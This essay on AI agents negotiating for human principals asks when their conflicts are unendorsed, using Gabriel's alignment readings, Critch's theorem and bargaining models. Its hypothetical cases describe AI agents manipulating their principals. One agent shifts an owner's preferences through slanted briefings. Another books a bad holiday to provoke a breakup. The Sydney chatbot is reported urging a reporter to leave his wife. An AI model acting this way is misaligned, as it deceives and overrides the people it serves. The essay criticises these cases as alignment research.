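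Peace can also be expensive to maintain. Powell describes cases in which a state would rather fight than keep paying indefinitely for the forces it needs to deter an attack. If each of two states had to spend 25 on weapons to preserve an even split of 100, peace would be worth only 25 to each, and a war worth 30 to each would be better for both. A disarmed peace would be worth 50 to each, but neither state may be able to trust the other to disarm. An outcome better for both than war is therefore available only if disarmament is possible.

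The spiteful patent owners would also both be better off letting the patent lapse than going to court, although no split is better for both than a lawsuit. At *a* = 2, a lawsuit is worth −30 to each of them, because each loses more from the other's expected 30 than she gains from her own. If the patent lapsed so that nobody earned anything, the result would be worth 0 to each. Calling the lawsuit chosen assumes that nobody could have arranged for the patent to lapse.

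The set of alternatives grows further if it includes earlier decisions about how to build the agents. Clifton suggests that AI agents could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what is needed to reach a deal. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), agents always have an efficient equilibrium available if they can share private information on agreed conditions and bind themselves to agreements. If such agents count as available, almost every fight over a divisible prize between principals with ordinary preferences had a better alternative when developers were designing the agents.

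This wide set suits the term "unendorsed conflict", which was meant to cover design mistakes. But the set should reasonably include only designs that somebody could have built. Clifton warns that early AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect an opponent or design a more trustworthy successor. For very complex agents, resource-intensive simulations might be the only way to find out how willing they are to fight.

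It isn't always clear which design would have been better, either. Perfect disclosure and commitment might remove some causes of war, but small improvements in them could make things worse. Clifton reports that the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports this concern. If an agent becomes better at convincing others that it will carry out its threats, it may make more of them, and the total losses from conflict may rise. Showing that two states could have avoided a war by building different agents would require showing how those agents would have behaved in the same dispute, including what they would have threatened.

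## What a principal orders and what it would endorse on reflection

Whether a conflict is unendorsed depends on what the principals want, but an AI agent usually has to work from an order. Suppose the owner of firm A hears that firm B copied the disputed invention from her. Furious, she tells her AI negotiator to concede nothing and to retaliate for anything firm B does. The next morning, firm B offers to split the licence income evenly. The split would give her 50, while a lawsuit is still worth 30 on average. An agent trying to do what she wants could accept or refuse the offer, depending on whether "what she wants" means what she ordered or what she would endorse on reflection.

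### Six readings of one order

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six goals that developers could give an AI agent. The table applies them to the owner's order.

| Reading | What the agent goes by | What it does with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | The words of the order | Refuses, and would refuse 95 as well |
| **Expressed intentions** | What she meant by the order | Refuses, unless she only meant a tough opening |
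| **Revealed preferences** | What her past behaviour suggests she prefers | Accepts, if she has usually settled |
| **Informed preferences** | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Depends on what she would learn |
| **Interests** | What is objectively best for her | Accepts, if the money is what matters most for her |
| **Values** | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | Depends on whose standards they are |

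An agent that followed only the words of its orders would retaliate against a polite letter asking for another week. Gabriel's example of this danger is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Similarly, when researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, it earned a high score by driving in circles without finishing the race.

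An agent can avoid taking an order too literally by looking for the intention behind the principal's words. People often say "concede nothing" when they mean "start high". But this doesn't help if the principal meant every word, and Gabriel notes that intentions can themselves be irrational, misinformed or harmful. A principal may also have no intention about an outcome she never considered, such as an even split with a public apology.

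The agent might fill those gaps by looking at her past behaviour. Suppose she threatened to sue in five earlier disputes and settled every time. The agent could infer that she prefers to settle, but she may only have been short of money or had weak claims. Gabriel describes the general problem that many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. Past behaviour is also weak evidence of what she would want in a rare situation, and this may be the first time she believes someone has stolen from her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, partly because they can be misinformed or harmful.

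Informed preferences come closest to endorsement on reflection. If the owner learned that firm B had made the invention independently, she might have no reason to be angry. However, Gabriel's version corrects only her facts and her choice of means. Reflection, as the Center on Long-Term Risk seems to use the word in its definitions, could also lead her to reconsider her goals.

The last two readings can depart from her will altogether. An agent that served her interests might accept the 50 even if she had calmly decided to refuse it. An agent that followed values would need to know whose values to follow, since she may think a thief deserves ruin while most people around her think a court should decide. Gabriel still favours principles based on values, because they can leave a person free to direct the agent within limits that protect others.

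Gabriel mainly considers one person with one agent. When two firms negotiate, the way a principal's agent reads her orders also affects what she is offered. If firm B's agent knows that hers will treat "concede nothing" as bluster, it can offer 35 and wait. She might then have good reason to want an agent that takes her literally, though she would dislike some of the resulting refusals.

### Which of her wishes count

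People have desires about their own desires. The owner may want to hurt firm B and also wish she were less vindictive. On one philosophical view, the desires a person wants to have represent her better than those she would rather not have. If that is right, she doesn't endorse the lawsuit her order leads to, because the order came from a desire she doesn't want to have.

That seems right for her, but it is less clear why a person's wish to have different desires should always override the desires they have. Another owner might be happy to accept 50 but have grown up admiring people who never back down, and wish he were one of them. On the same view, he would endorse a lawsuit he doesn't want. But his admiration for stubborn people is also just something he happens to feel, and he might give it up if he thought about where it came from.

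Ideal-adviser theories start instead from a better-informed version of the person. On these theories, what is good for the owner is what she would advise herself to do if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. The advice is for the owner as she actually is, so a calm adviser who doesn't need a cooling-off period would still tell the furious owner to take one.

Critics doubt that any adviser could know enough and still speak for the owner. To compare a settlement with a lawsuit, the adviser would need to know what living with each is like. Someone who had just spent three years in court might experience a settlement mostly as relief, but the owner today would not. Experiencing the two in the opposite order might lead to different advice. An adviser who knew the history of every commercial dispute might also find the patent too trivial to care about, and it is hard to see why the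 adviser's indifference should decide what the owner wants.

### When fair procedures disagree

Suppose the owner could think the matter over by spending a month alone with the complete file, arguing the case with her business partners, or spending a week with firm B's engineers. Each option would give her only true information, and nobody would try to manipulate her. She would accept 50 after the month alone, insist on 60 after talking with her partners, and accept 40 after the week with the engineers.

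The owner can't settle which result is authoritative by looking back, because she would probably think well of whichever procedure had led to her current view. She could choose the procedure in advance, but today she is furious and would pick the partners who share her outrage. A calmer version of her would choose better, but there are three possible calmer versions of her, and they disagree.

The problem matters less here because Firm B would concede up to 70 to avoid a lawsuit. The three procedures differ only on the terms of a settlement, and under all of them she would prefer some available settlement to going to court. The lawsuit is therefore unendorsed whichever procedure is right.

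If her partners would instead lead her to insist on 75, the lawsuit would be chosen under one fair procedure and unendorsed under two, and there may be no further fact that settles which it is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's category of "obviously" unendorsed conflicts could be made more exact by including a conflict only if every reasonable procedure would reject it. Someone would still have to decide which procedures are reasonable, but excluding brainwashing is much easier than finding the single best way to reflect.

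### A principal with no single will

So far, the owner has held one view at a time. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that most proposals for aligning AI overlook how often people are in conflict with themselves. It uses a simple model in which a person has several parts with different goals, one shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean the result of that process, the wishes of the parts, or the result of a better process for combining those wishes. The same model fits a firm whose directors disagree.

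Suppose one part of the owner wants revenge, another wants money, and a third wants a quiet life. She can sue, settle for 50, or drop her claim after publicly accusing firm B of theft. The accusation earns her no money but takes only an afternoon.

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenge** | Sue | Accuse | Settle |
| **Money** | Settle | Sue | Accuse |
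| **Quiet life** | Accuse | Settle | Sue |

If two parts always outvote the third, she prefers suing to accusing, accusing to settling, and settling to suing. Her agent can therefore get any of these three answers by choosing the order of its questions. If it first asks whether she would rather accuse or settle, she chooses to accuse, then to sue when offered that instead. If it first asks whether she would rather sue or accuse, she chooses to sue, then to settle when offered that instead. An agent could determine the outcome this way by accident, even while following her every answer.

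When a principal's orders conflict with what she would endorse on reflection, asking her how she would like to resolve the conflict may not help. *The self-unalignment problem* suggests that people's preferences and their preferences about those preferences can fit together in many stable ways, possibly infinitely many.

The post also discusses a theorem by Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto-optimal, it must over time give priority to the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. The post calls this result "somewhat cruel". It could be unfortunate for the owner. If the vengeful part of her correctly expects firm B to act in bad faith, revenge gains influence over the agent's aims, although being right about firm B is no reason to think that revenge is worth having.

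Its real example is a conversation between Microsoft's chatbot Sydney and a *New York Times* reporter. The chatbot declared its love for the reporter and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, and he got one. The post concludes that almost any behaviour can count as aligned if nobody has said how an AI should treat a person whose desires conflict, not that Sydney was well aligned.

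This criticism also applies to endorsement on reflection, but only for some conflicts. If every part of the owner would rather settle than fight a ten-year lawsuit that bankrupts both firms, she rejects that lawsuit however she combines their preferences. This is the Pareto test applied within one person. But in the ordinary lawsuit, the part of her that wants revenge ranks suing first, so she doesn't clearly endorse or reject it, and her agent would be wrong to report a firm preference either way.

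### When the agent changes what its principal wants

An agent can also alter the preferences it is supposed to serve, as in the example of the two leaders who learned to hate each other from their advisers' briefings. *The self-unalignment problem* gives an everyday example, in which a user asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work. Making the user care less about friends, family and sport would probably achieve that, at least for a while.

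In a dispute, corruption could start with an agent that overestimates how ready its principal is to fight. Suppose the owner of firm A is calm and would accept any share of at least 30, but her agent believes she would insist on 80. It sends her reports of firm B's past misconduct because it expects her to want them, and it drafts her letters in an angry tone. Reading these makes her less willing to compromise. The agent takes her reaction as partly confirming its belief, though it also notices that she is milder than it thought.

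Say that each month the owner and the agent's picture of her both move a quarter of the way towards each other.

| | Least the owner would accept | Least the agent thinks she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 30 | 80 |
| **After one month** | 42.5 | 67.5 |
| **After two months** | about 49 | about 61 |
| **After three months** | about 52 | about 58 |

Both figures approach 55. If firm B's owner has a similar agent, then after three months each owner insists on more than half, so no split can satisfy both. Neither owner wanted to fight at the start. The monthly rate is invented, and we do not know how far real briefings would move people.

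By the end, the agent's picture of the owner almost matches her current wishes, and she would sincerely approve of the lawsuit. To find the corruption, someone would need a record of what she wanted before the briefings began.

We could also ask whether she would have changed her mind if the agent had started with a different belief about her. If it had correctly believed that she would accept 30, she would have stayed at 30, even though firm B's conduct was the same. So the agent's mistake changed her mind, rather than the facts about firm B. This test can at least partly distinguish corruption from honest persuasion, because a good argument about firm B should not depend on what the agent first assumed about her.

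### Acting on what she would endorse

If people can order things they would not endorse on reflection, an agent might seem entitled to disobey them for their own good. *The self-unalignment problem* gives an example of where this could lead. A user asks an AI for a pleasant place to go on holiday with a partner. After simulating years of the user's inner dialogue, the AI concludes that the user really wants to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

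Even if the AI in this story is right about what the user would eventually decide, it is behaving outrageously, because the user asked for a holiday and never had the chance to reflect.

But an agent that classifies a conflict as unendorsed may not use whatever means it likes to prevent it. A doctor who believes a patient would regret refusing an operation may still have no right to operate. The owner's agent could tell her about firm B's offer, compare 50 with 30, and ask whether her order still stands. It would use its guess about what she would endorse on reflection to decide when to ask, and leave the decision about the order to her.

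Asking the owner to confirm an order has limits, because a corrupted owner will confirm it. Gabriel also expects that powerful AI systems may work too quickly for continuous human direction and will need sound defaults. The owner could set some of these defaults herself before any dispute begins, such as a 48-hour wait before her agent retaliates in any way. The delay will annoy her when she is furious, but she chose it, and that seems easier to defend than a delay based on the agent's private theory of her character.

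Some restraint also protects others rather than the owner. Gabriel cites the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm others. If the agent refuses to sabotage firm B's servers, it does so for firm B's sake, so it doesn't need to show that the owner would later approve.

### A principal who still wants the fight

Reflection doesn't always make people more peaceful. Gabriel attributes to the philosopher David Hume the view that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including harming themselves or others.

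Suppose firm B did copy the invention and its owner boasted about it. The owner of firm A waits a year, reads everything, and listens to people who think she should settle. She knows that suing will leave her 20 worse off on average than settling. She still wants to sue, because she cares more about a public judgment against a thief than about the money.

Before calling this a chosen conflict, her agent should find out whether a settlement could give her what she wants from the court. She might accept 50 and a public admission. If firm B's owner would never admit anything, no settlement firm B would accept is good enough for her, and she has chosen the conflict.

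Reflection can even lead a peaceful principal to choose conflict. Gabriel discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by getting used to having little. A small supplier that has given way to firm B for twenty years might accept 31 without complaint. If its owner came to see this as a habit formed under pressure, he might insist on 60 and be willing to sue for it. An account of reflection that always favoured settlement would have to leave his earlier preference uncorrected.

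One could avoid these results by defining reflection to include morality. According to Gabriel, philosophers including Immanuel Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen have held versions of the view that rationality requires choosing worthwhile ends as well as good means. If revenge is never worthwhile, no fully rational owner would endorse a lawsuit fought for revenge. But Gabriel notes that there is little agreement about which ends this kind of rationality would rule out. The definition would also defeat the purpose of the term "unendorsed conflict", since every unjust war would count as unendorsed, even one that a dictator ordered after decades of thought.

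Whether most conflicts between AI agents would be unendorsed depends on what people want when they have time to think, and on how often they write their orders after thinking. The concept of unendorsed conflict does not imply that most would be.

### Choosing in advance and choosing in the moment

Some indirect evidence comes from experiments in which people programmed machines to act for them. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers in total. Participants faced a social dilemma, in which each person does best by taking an action that leaves everyone worse off if all take it. They imagined being in a car and decided whether to turn on the air conditioning, which made them more comfortable but harmed the environment.

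Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 American participants each played ten rounds with three other people. They all decided at the same time whether to turn on the air conditioning, and could not communicate. Half of them chose after the car had stopped. The others programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance, and were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

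The other experiments looked at why this happened and how far it extended. Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, summarises them:

- In the second, programming made short-term selfish rewards less salient, which led to more cooperation.
- In the third, people who programmed their vehicles still cooperated more when they could change the program during the game.
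- In the fourth, participants adjusted their programs in response to how the others behaved.
- In the fifth, the effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma without any cars.

In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch explains that the researchers had expected people to become more selfish when an AI represented them, as earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested. That worry has some basis. A machine can make cheating easier, for instance, if its user can set a goal without spelling out the dishonest steps needed to reach it.

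The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people would reject many conflicts on reflection. But the angry owner also gave her order in advance. Programming helped in the experiments because it made the immediate reward, a cooler car, less tempting. When the owner writes "concede nothing and retaliate", she is tempted by the pleasure of hitting back, which is probably strongest at that moment. Her agent may keep carrying out the order after she has calmed down. A rule she wrote before the dispute would more closely match what the participants did.

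The first experiment also compared different people, so nobody chose both ways and then said which choice they endorsed. It shows that the timing of a decision can change it, but not that people endorse the earlier one. None of the participants thought that another driver had robbed them. The fourth experiment comes closest to a dispute, and its participants' programs varied with how others treated them.

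Later studies have mostly had similar results. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, the closest to a replication, again found more cooperation when participants programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance than when they dealt with others directly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a different game, in which members of a group facing a shared risk decide how much to contribute to the common good. Delegating to an artificial agent increased both cooperation and the group's chances of success, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans with agents.

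Participants in that study also wrongly believed that the artificial agents would contribute less. A similar mistake could do more damage in a dispute. If each patent owner expects the other's agent to be more aggressive than it is, both may order their own agents to be tougher than either would like.

Even calm people may not program exactly what they want. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied what is lost when people delegate to algorithms. Participants in their game kept their own money only if the group's contributions reached a target. They could program delegates that solved the problem, but not very precisely. An order to a negotiating agent could be similarly imprecise, even if its principal wrote it in a good mood.

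People may also want different rules for their own machines than for everyone else's. De Melo points to research on accidents in which an autonomous vehicle must put someone at risk. People want other people's vehicles to save as many lives as possible, even if that means sacrificing the driver, but they want their own to protect the driver.

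## When endorsement is judged: before the gamble or after the loss

People's judgments change when they calm down and when they learn how things turned out. The owner of firm A might approve a risky demand and then, after it leads to a lawsuit, wish her agent had asked for less. Her values needn't have changed. Whether she endorsed the lawsuit depends on which of her two judgments counts.

As in the earlier dispute, only firm B knows what a lawsuit would cost it. This time, the cost is 20 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. As before, B will concede up to 70 if its cost is 20 and up to 55 if its cost is 5.

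| | A demands 55 | A demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **B's cost is 20 (probability 0.8)** | A gets 55, B gets 45 | A gets 70, B gets 30 |
| **B's cost is 5 (probability 0.2)** | A gets 55, B gets 45 | Lawsuit, worth 30 to A and 45 to B |
| **Average** | A gets 55, B gets 45 | A gets 62, B gets 33 |

Demanding 70 is better for firm A on average, so its agent rationally risks a lawsuit. The demand gives A an 80 percent chance of getting 70, a 10 percent chance of winning in court and ending up with 80, and a 10 percent chance of losing and ending up with −20.

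If A loses in court, its owner is 75 worse off than if A had demanded 55, and she will probably regret demanding 70. But her regret doesn't prove that A acted against her wishes, because she might tell it to demand 70 again if she faced the same odds tomorrow.

A good result doesn't prove that the owner endorsed the decision, either. Demanding 70 is worthwhile only if B's cost is 20 with probability above 0.625. An agent that demanded 70 when the probability was 0.5 would still get it half the time, and its owner might never find out that it had made a bad bet for her.

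She may also care about more than the average payoff. If losing 20 would bankrupt her firm, she might prefer a guaranteed 55. A lawsuit would then be unendorsed even if her agent had the odds right, because she would have objected to the risk before knowing the result.

### Three standards of efficiency

Economists have a standard way of separating these judgments. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency. They consider judging an arrangement ex ante (before anyone has private information), interim (when each party has its own), or ex post (when everything is known). At each stage, the comparison can include either every alternative or only those that would work even though the parties can lie about what they know.

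An arrangement is efficient at a given stage if it isn't Pareto-inferior when judged then. At the interim stage, firm B already knows whether its costs are high or low, so a high-cost B and a low-cost B count separately. The table shows whether demanding 70 is efficient at each stage.

| | If B can't prove its cost | If B can prove its cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | No | No |
| **Interim** | Yes | No |
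| **Ex post** | Yes | No |

Both firms would do better on average if they agreed to a fixed split of 65 for A and 35 for B before B learns its cost. A would get 65 instead of an average of 62, and B would get 35 instead of an average of 33. But if B then learned that its cost was only 5, it would rather go to court for 45 than keep its 35. The agreement works only if both firms sign it before then and something holds them to it.

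At the interim stage, it is too late for that agreement. Suppose A's agent tries to avoid some lawsuits by asking B what its cost is. If B says 5, the agent settles for 55 one time in ten and sues the other nine times. A firm B whose cost is 20 could then get an average of 31.5 by saying 5, so the agent would have to lower its demand from 70 to 68.5 to keep that firm honest. The lower demand would cost A an average of 1.2, while avoiding a few lawsuits would gain it only 0.5. The risk of a lawsuit makes lying unprofitable, and A can't reduce that risk without either losing money or making one kind of firm B worse off.

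The demand can also be efficient ex post, even though both firms would prefer an even split to the lawsuit. A rule that relied on B to report its own cost and gave B an even split when that cost was 5 would have to offer B as much when it was 20, and A would then get less than 70. If B's cost could be known, this constraint would not apply and the lawsuit would clearly be wasteful. Clifton's test for costly conflict doesn't account for the possibility of lying, so the lawsuit counts as costly even if A's owner was right to risk it.

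Arrangements that are efficient ex post can also be inefficient ex ante. Suppose two firms are deciding how to divide a patent, and nobody yet knows whose products will use it. The patent will be worth 100 to the firm that uses it and 50 to the other, and each firm is equally likely to be the user. An equal split gives each firm 37.5 on average, while giving the whole patent to the firm that uses it gives each 50 on average. But once the firms know which of them will use the patent, any move away from an equal split would hurt one of them.

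In the model in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025), an arrangement is efficient ex ante only if a single weighting of the parties' interests justifies what it does in every possible situation. Ex post efficiency allows the weights to differ between situations. In the patent example, an equal split favours whichever firm has less use for the patent, so which firm gets more weight depends on the market.

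A firm that agreed to give the patent to whichever firm needed it would have a 50 percent chance of ending up with nothing. If that happened, it would prefer an equal split. But this preference, like a gambler's wish to have bet on the other horse, doesn't show that the original agreement was a mistake.

### The date on the approval

In its third post, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks what a principal would have endorsed when the agent was deployed. This is usually an ex ante judgment, about a dispute that hasn't arisen. If the agent stops to ask before it sues, the principal gives an interim judgment. If she complains after the verdict, her judgment is ex post. She could reasonably give a different answer each time without changing her values.

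The parties have no private advantage to protect when they make their earliest judgment, which is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to treat that judgment as final. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies how the limits of contracting depend on whether the parties commit before or after receiving private information. The difference can be large. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that private information can stop a buyer and a seller from making some trades that would benefit both, if each can walk away after learning their own valuation. *Pricing Novel Goods* (2022) describes a mechanism that avoids this problem when the seller learns her valuation late, but she has to agree to it before she learns her valuation, because some sellers would refuse afterwards.

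But early approval doesn't always last. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of a rule that is efficient given the incentive constraints but that everyone might vote to abandon. The rule can be the best available across all the situations the parties might face and still be unpopular in the one they are in. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if the parties would not vote to abandon it in this way, and prove that efficient durable rules exist.

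If both patent owners would vote today to replace their agents' bargaining rule, it seems perverse to hold them to it just because they approved it last year. An owner who wants to leave a fixed split because her own cost turned out to be low has a much weaker complaint, since the other firm accepted the split partly because it would bind her in this situation.

### A proof that nobody could give

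The agents could also avoid the lawsuit if B's agent could prove B's cost. A would then demand 70 when B's cost was 20 and 55 when it was 5, for an average of 67. B would still get 30 or 45, just as before. The whole gain of 5 comes from avoiding a one in five chance of a lawsuit that wastes 25.

So the gamble can be both chosen and unendorsed, depending on the alternative it is compared with. If the agents can't prove anything, A's owner endorses the demand and accepts the risk. But compared with a design that allows disclosure, the lawsuits benefit nobody. The owners would have to choose that design before the dispute, which makes this similar to the earlier case of the two states whose agents nobody could inspect.

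But B's owner might have had a good reason to reject disclosure. If the probability that B's cost is 20 were 0.6 instead of 0.8, A's agent would make the safe demand of 55. B would always get 45, and there would be no lawsuits. Disclosure would raise A's average to 64 and lower B's to 36. An owner who expected cautious opponents would therefore prefer an agent that does not disclose, and might stand by that choice even after meeting an opponent who wasn't cautious.

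That makes it harder to call every lawsuit caused by private information a design mistake. Disclosure has to benefit B's owner in the disputes she could have expected, or somebody has to compensate her for what she would lose. For instance, A could share its gain by paying for the right to inspect her agent.

### When both sides expect to win

In the gamble described so far, the owners agree about who would win in court. Suppose instead that each owner thinks her own firm would win with probability 0.8. Each then expects 60 from a lawsuit (80 less the 20 it costs) and prefers it to an even split. No split can give both of them 60, so they go to court, and each approves of going.

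The two beliefs can't both be true, because the probabilities add up to 1.6. If the odds are really even, both firms would have done better with an even split. Because settling avoids the costs of fighting, the firms can be a little too optimistic and still settle, as long as their two probabilities add up to no more than 1.4. Before the 1904 war, Russia was nearly certain it would win and Japan put its own chances at fifty-fifty, so their probabilities added up to nearly 1.5.

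Both owners want this lawsuit, but whether they endorse it is questionable because their reasons are incompatible. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The lawsuit is better for A than an even split only if A's chance of winning is above 0.7, and better for B only if A's chance is below 0.3, so the owners can't both be right to prefer it.

One response is to discount an agreement unless some single set of beliefs would make it good for everyone. The parties' own beliefs can still differ. Suppose two firms each invest 10 in research that will pay each of them 20 if it succeeds. One thinks the chance of success is 60 percent and the other thinks it is 90 percent. Any chance above 50 percent makes the investment good for both, so their disagreement doesn't matter. We can tell that the lawsuit fails this test without knowing who would win.

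Defenders of the ex ante standard can reply that a principal has to act on her own beliefs. If A's owner really does have an 80 percent chance of winning, and her agent accepts an even split because the two owners can't both be right, she gives up 10 on average because of the other owner's mistake. Discounting every agreement that depends on the parties holding different beliefs would also rule out ordinary bets between adults and much of the trade in company shares.

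The reply is a good reason not to force an even split on her, but it is less convincing as a defence of the lawsuit. If she is right about the odds, both firms would do better with a settlement that gave her 70 than with a lawsuit, and B's owner would accept it if she also knew the odds. Unlike an ordinary bet for money, the lawsuit also costs 40 before anyone collects.

The owners could avoid most of the waste even if they still disagreed. Suppose a private arbitrator could decide the case exactly as the court would, at almost no cost. Each owner would then expect about 80 from arbitration, compared with 60 from the lawsuit, so both would prefer arbitration. The lawsuit is their best option only if they have no cheaper way to settle who is right. States more often lack such an alternative, because it is hard to find out who would win a war without fighting it.

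If there is no arbitrator, whether the lawsuit is endorsed depends largely on whether the owners would stay as confident after hearing each other's reasons. Suppose each learns that the other is just as confident, hears why, and lowers her estimate of winning to 0.65. A lawsuit is now worth 45 to each, and both accept an even split. The original lawsuit was unendorsed because neither had considered the other's confidence, which was relevant. If both still estimate 0.8 after hearing everything, then by any standard based on her own beliefs, each has chosen to fight. Under a stricter account of reflection, in which principals learn the true odds, the lawsuit would always be unendorsed, but this account assumes knowledge they could not gain by thinking.

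### An agent that settles its principals' bets

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two principals, both nations, deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on its policy, each may build its own system and race the other. A joint policy that appeals to both could prevent this, so Critch asks what a Pareto-optimal policy looks like when the nations have different beliefs.

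Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the answer with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either divide the cake equally or give it all to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27.

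A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights can't offer them this deal, because it would divide the cake the same way whatever the colour. Under Critch's theorem, the agent instead multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's interests now count nine times as much as Bob's. Giving her the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, so she gets all of it.

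The economist John Harsanyi had shown that fixed weights are enough when principals share beliefs. When beliefs differ, even mild disagreements add up. Suppose the agent observes ten events in a row that Alice thought were each 60 percent likely and Bob thought were each 40 percent likely. Alice's interests now count about 58 times as much as Bob's. Bob would have agreed to this in advance because he expected the shift to favour him.

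The deal is an example of spurious unanimity. Whatever the real chance of a red cake, Alice's and Bob's average payoffs add up to 30, compared with 40 if they always share. If the chance is even, each gets 15 on average, which is less than they would get from half a cake every time. In the theorem, "Pareto-optimal" means that no other policy is better for both principals according to their own beliefs, and those beliefs may be badly wrong.

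Anyone who thinks mutually optimistic firms don't really endorse their lawsuit should therefore have doubts about this agent too. Critch and Russell partly address this worry by assuming the principals know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own, an assumption they call critical. It excludes a Bob who would have changed his mind if he had known how sure Alice was, but it still allows a Bob who is stubbornly wrong.

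Bob's regret is also predictable. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help negotiations, provided the principals are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. A nation that has lost nearly all its influence over a shared AI system may not be willing to. If it can still start a war, its earlier endorsement of the policy gives the other nation little protection.

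The bet may still be worth making, because a shared system that wastes a quarter of the cake could be much better for both nations than an arms race. The same beliefs that make the bet wasteful also make joint ownership attractive enough to accept.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

A principal can want her agent to make a threat without wanting it to carry the threat out. Suppose the two patent firms would otherwise split the income evenly, but A's agent demands 80 and threatens a trade boycott that would leave each firm with −50. A's owner thinks B is 90 percent likely to give in, so the threat is worth 67 to her on average (0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 50).

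If B refuses, the boycott gives her −50, while dropping the threat and splitting the income would give her 50, so she would like to drop it. But if B knows that she can drop the threat, B has little reason to give in. She may therefore want an agent that will carry out the boycott even if she begs it not to.

The safeguard described earlier, in which an agent checks with its principal before doing something irreversible, is in tension with making binding threats, because asking the owner for permission at the last moment would defeat the purpose of an agent that makes them. An owner who knowingly chose such an agent endorsed a 10 percent chance of a boycott. If she instead told her agent to bluff and it carried out the threat anyway, the boycott was unendorsed, though the two boycotts could look the same to firm B.

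B's owner might also have a policy she endorses, such as never giving in to threats. If most firms that threaten boycotts are bluffing, her refusals usually do her no harm, and they may discourage later threats. If nine in ten firms give in and nine in ten threats are bluffs, both owners can be right about the odds and still end up in the rare pair whose policies lead to conflict.

This differs from mutual optimism about a lawsuit, where the patent owners' estimates of their chances in court contradicted each other. The two estimates here concern different firms and can both be accurate, so discussing the averages would not have changed either owner's mind. The boycott as an event is unendorsed for both, because each would have preferred an even split that the other would have accepted, but each had accepted the risk of a boycott as part of her policy. The policy seems to be the right basis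 for judging whether her agent served her faithfully.

Other threats fail because the agents misjudge each other's beliefs. Refusing leaves B with 50 if A is bluffing and −50 if the threat is real, while giving in leaves B with 20. B should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 30 percent likely to be real. Suppose A's agent believes that B's agent puts the likelihood at 60 percent, so it irrevocably commits to the boycott. But B's agent puts it at 20 percent and refuses.

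A's agent would not have made the threat if it had known B's estimate, and B's agent would have given in if it had known the threat was real. Neither owner would endorse the boycott that follows. Asking B's agent for its estimate beforehand might not have helped, because an agent that wants to avoid threats has reason to claim it never believes them.

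## Social dilemmas in which each principal approves its own AI's action

The boycott happened because the agents misjudged each other. But in social dilemmas, such as the earlier one about air conditioning in cars, two agents can produce a result that neither principal wants even if they know everything about each other and make no mistakes.

Suppose the two patent firms have settled, and each now holds research that the other could use. Their agents decide at the same moment, and only once, whether to share it. Each firm starts with a payoff of 1. A firm that shares lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other firm's by 3. The table gives firm A's payoff first.

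| | B's agent shares | B's agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A's agent withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever firm B's agent does, firm A gets 1 more if its own agent withholds, and the same holds for firm B. Both agents therefore withhold, and each firm ends up with 1 instead of 3.

### The move, the result and the design

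Afterwards, someone could put three questions to the owner of firm A:

- **Does she approve of her agent's move, given what B's agent did?** Yes. Sharing would have left her with 0.
- **Does she approve of the joint result?** No. Both firms would have had 3 if both agents had shared.
- **Does she approve of the design that left her agent unable to make its sharing conditional on the other's?** No, if a different design would have got both firms 3.

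B's owner would say the same. Their answers are consistent because each question involves comparing what happened with a different alternative: another move by one agent, another pair of moves, or another pair of agents.

Asking the owner for permission would not have helped. If A's agent had described the situation to her accurately, she would have told it to withhold. Ordering it to share no matter what would have left her worse off, with 0. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, make a similar point about training AI agents to be generous. An agent that negotiates contracts shouldn't split the difference if its principal could get a better deal. Here, the owner wants an agent that shares only if the other agent does.

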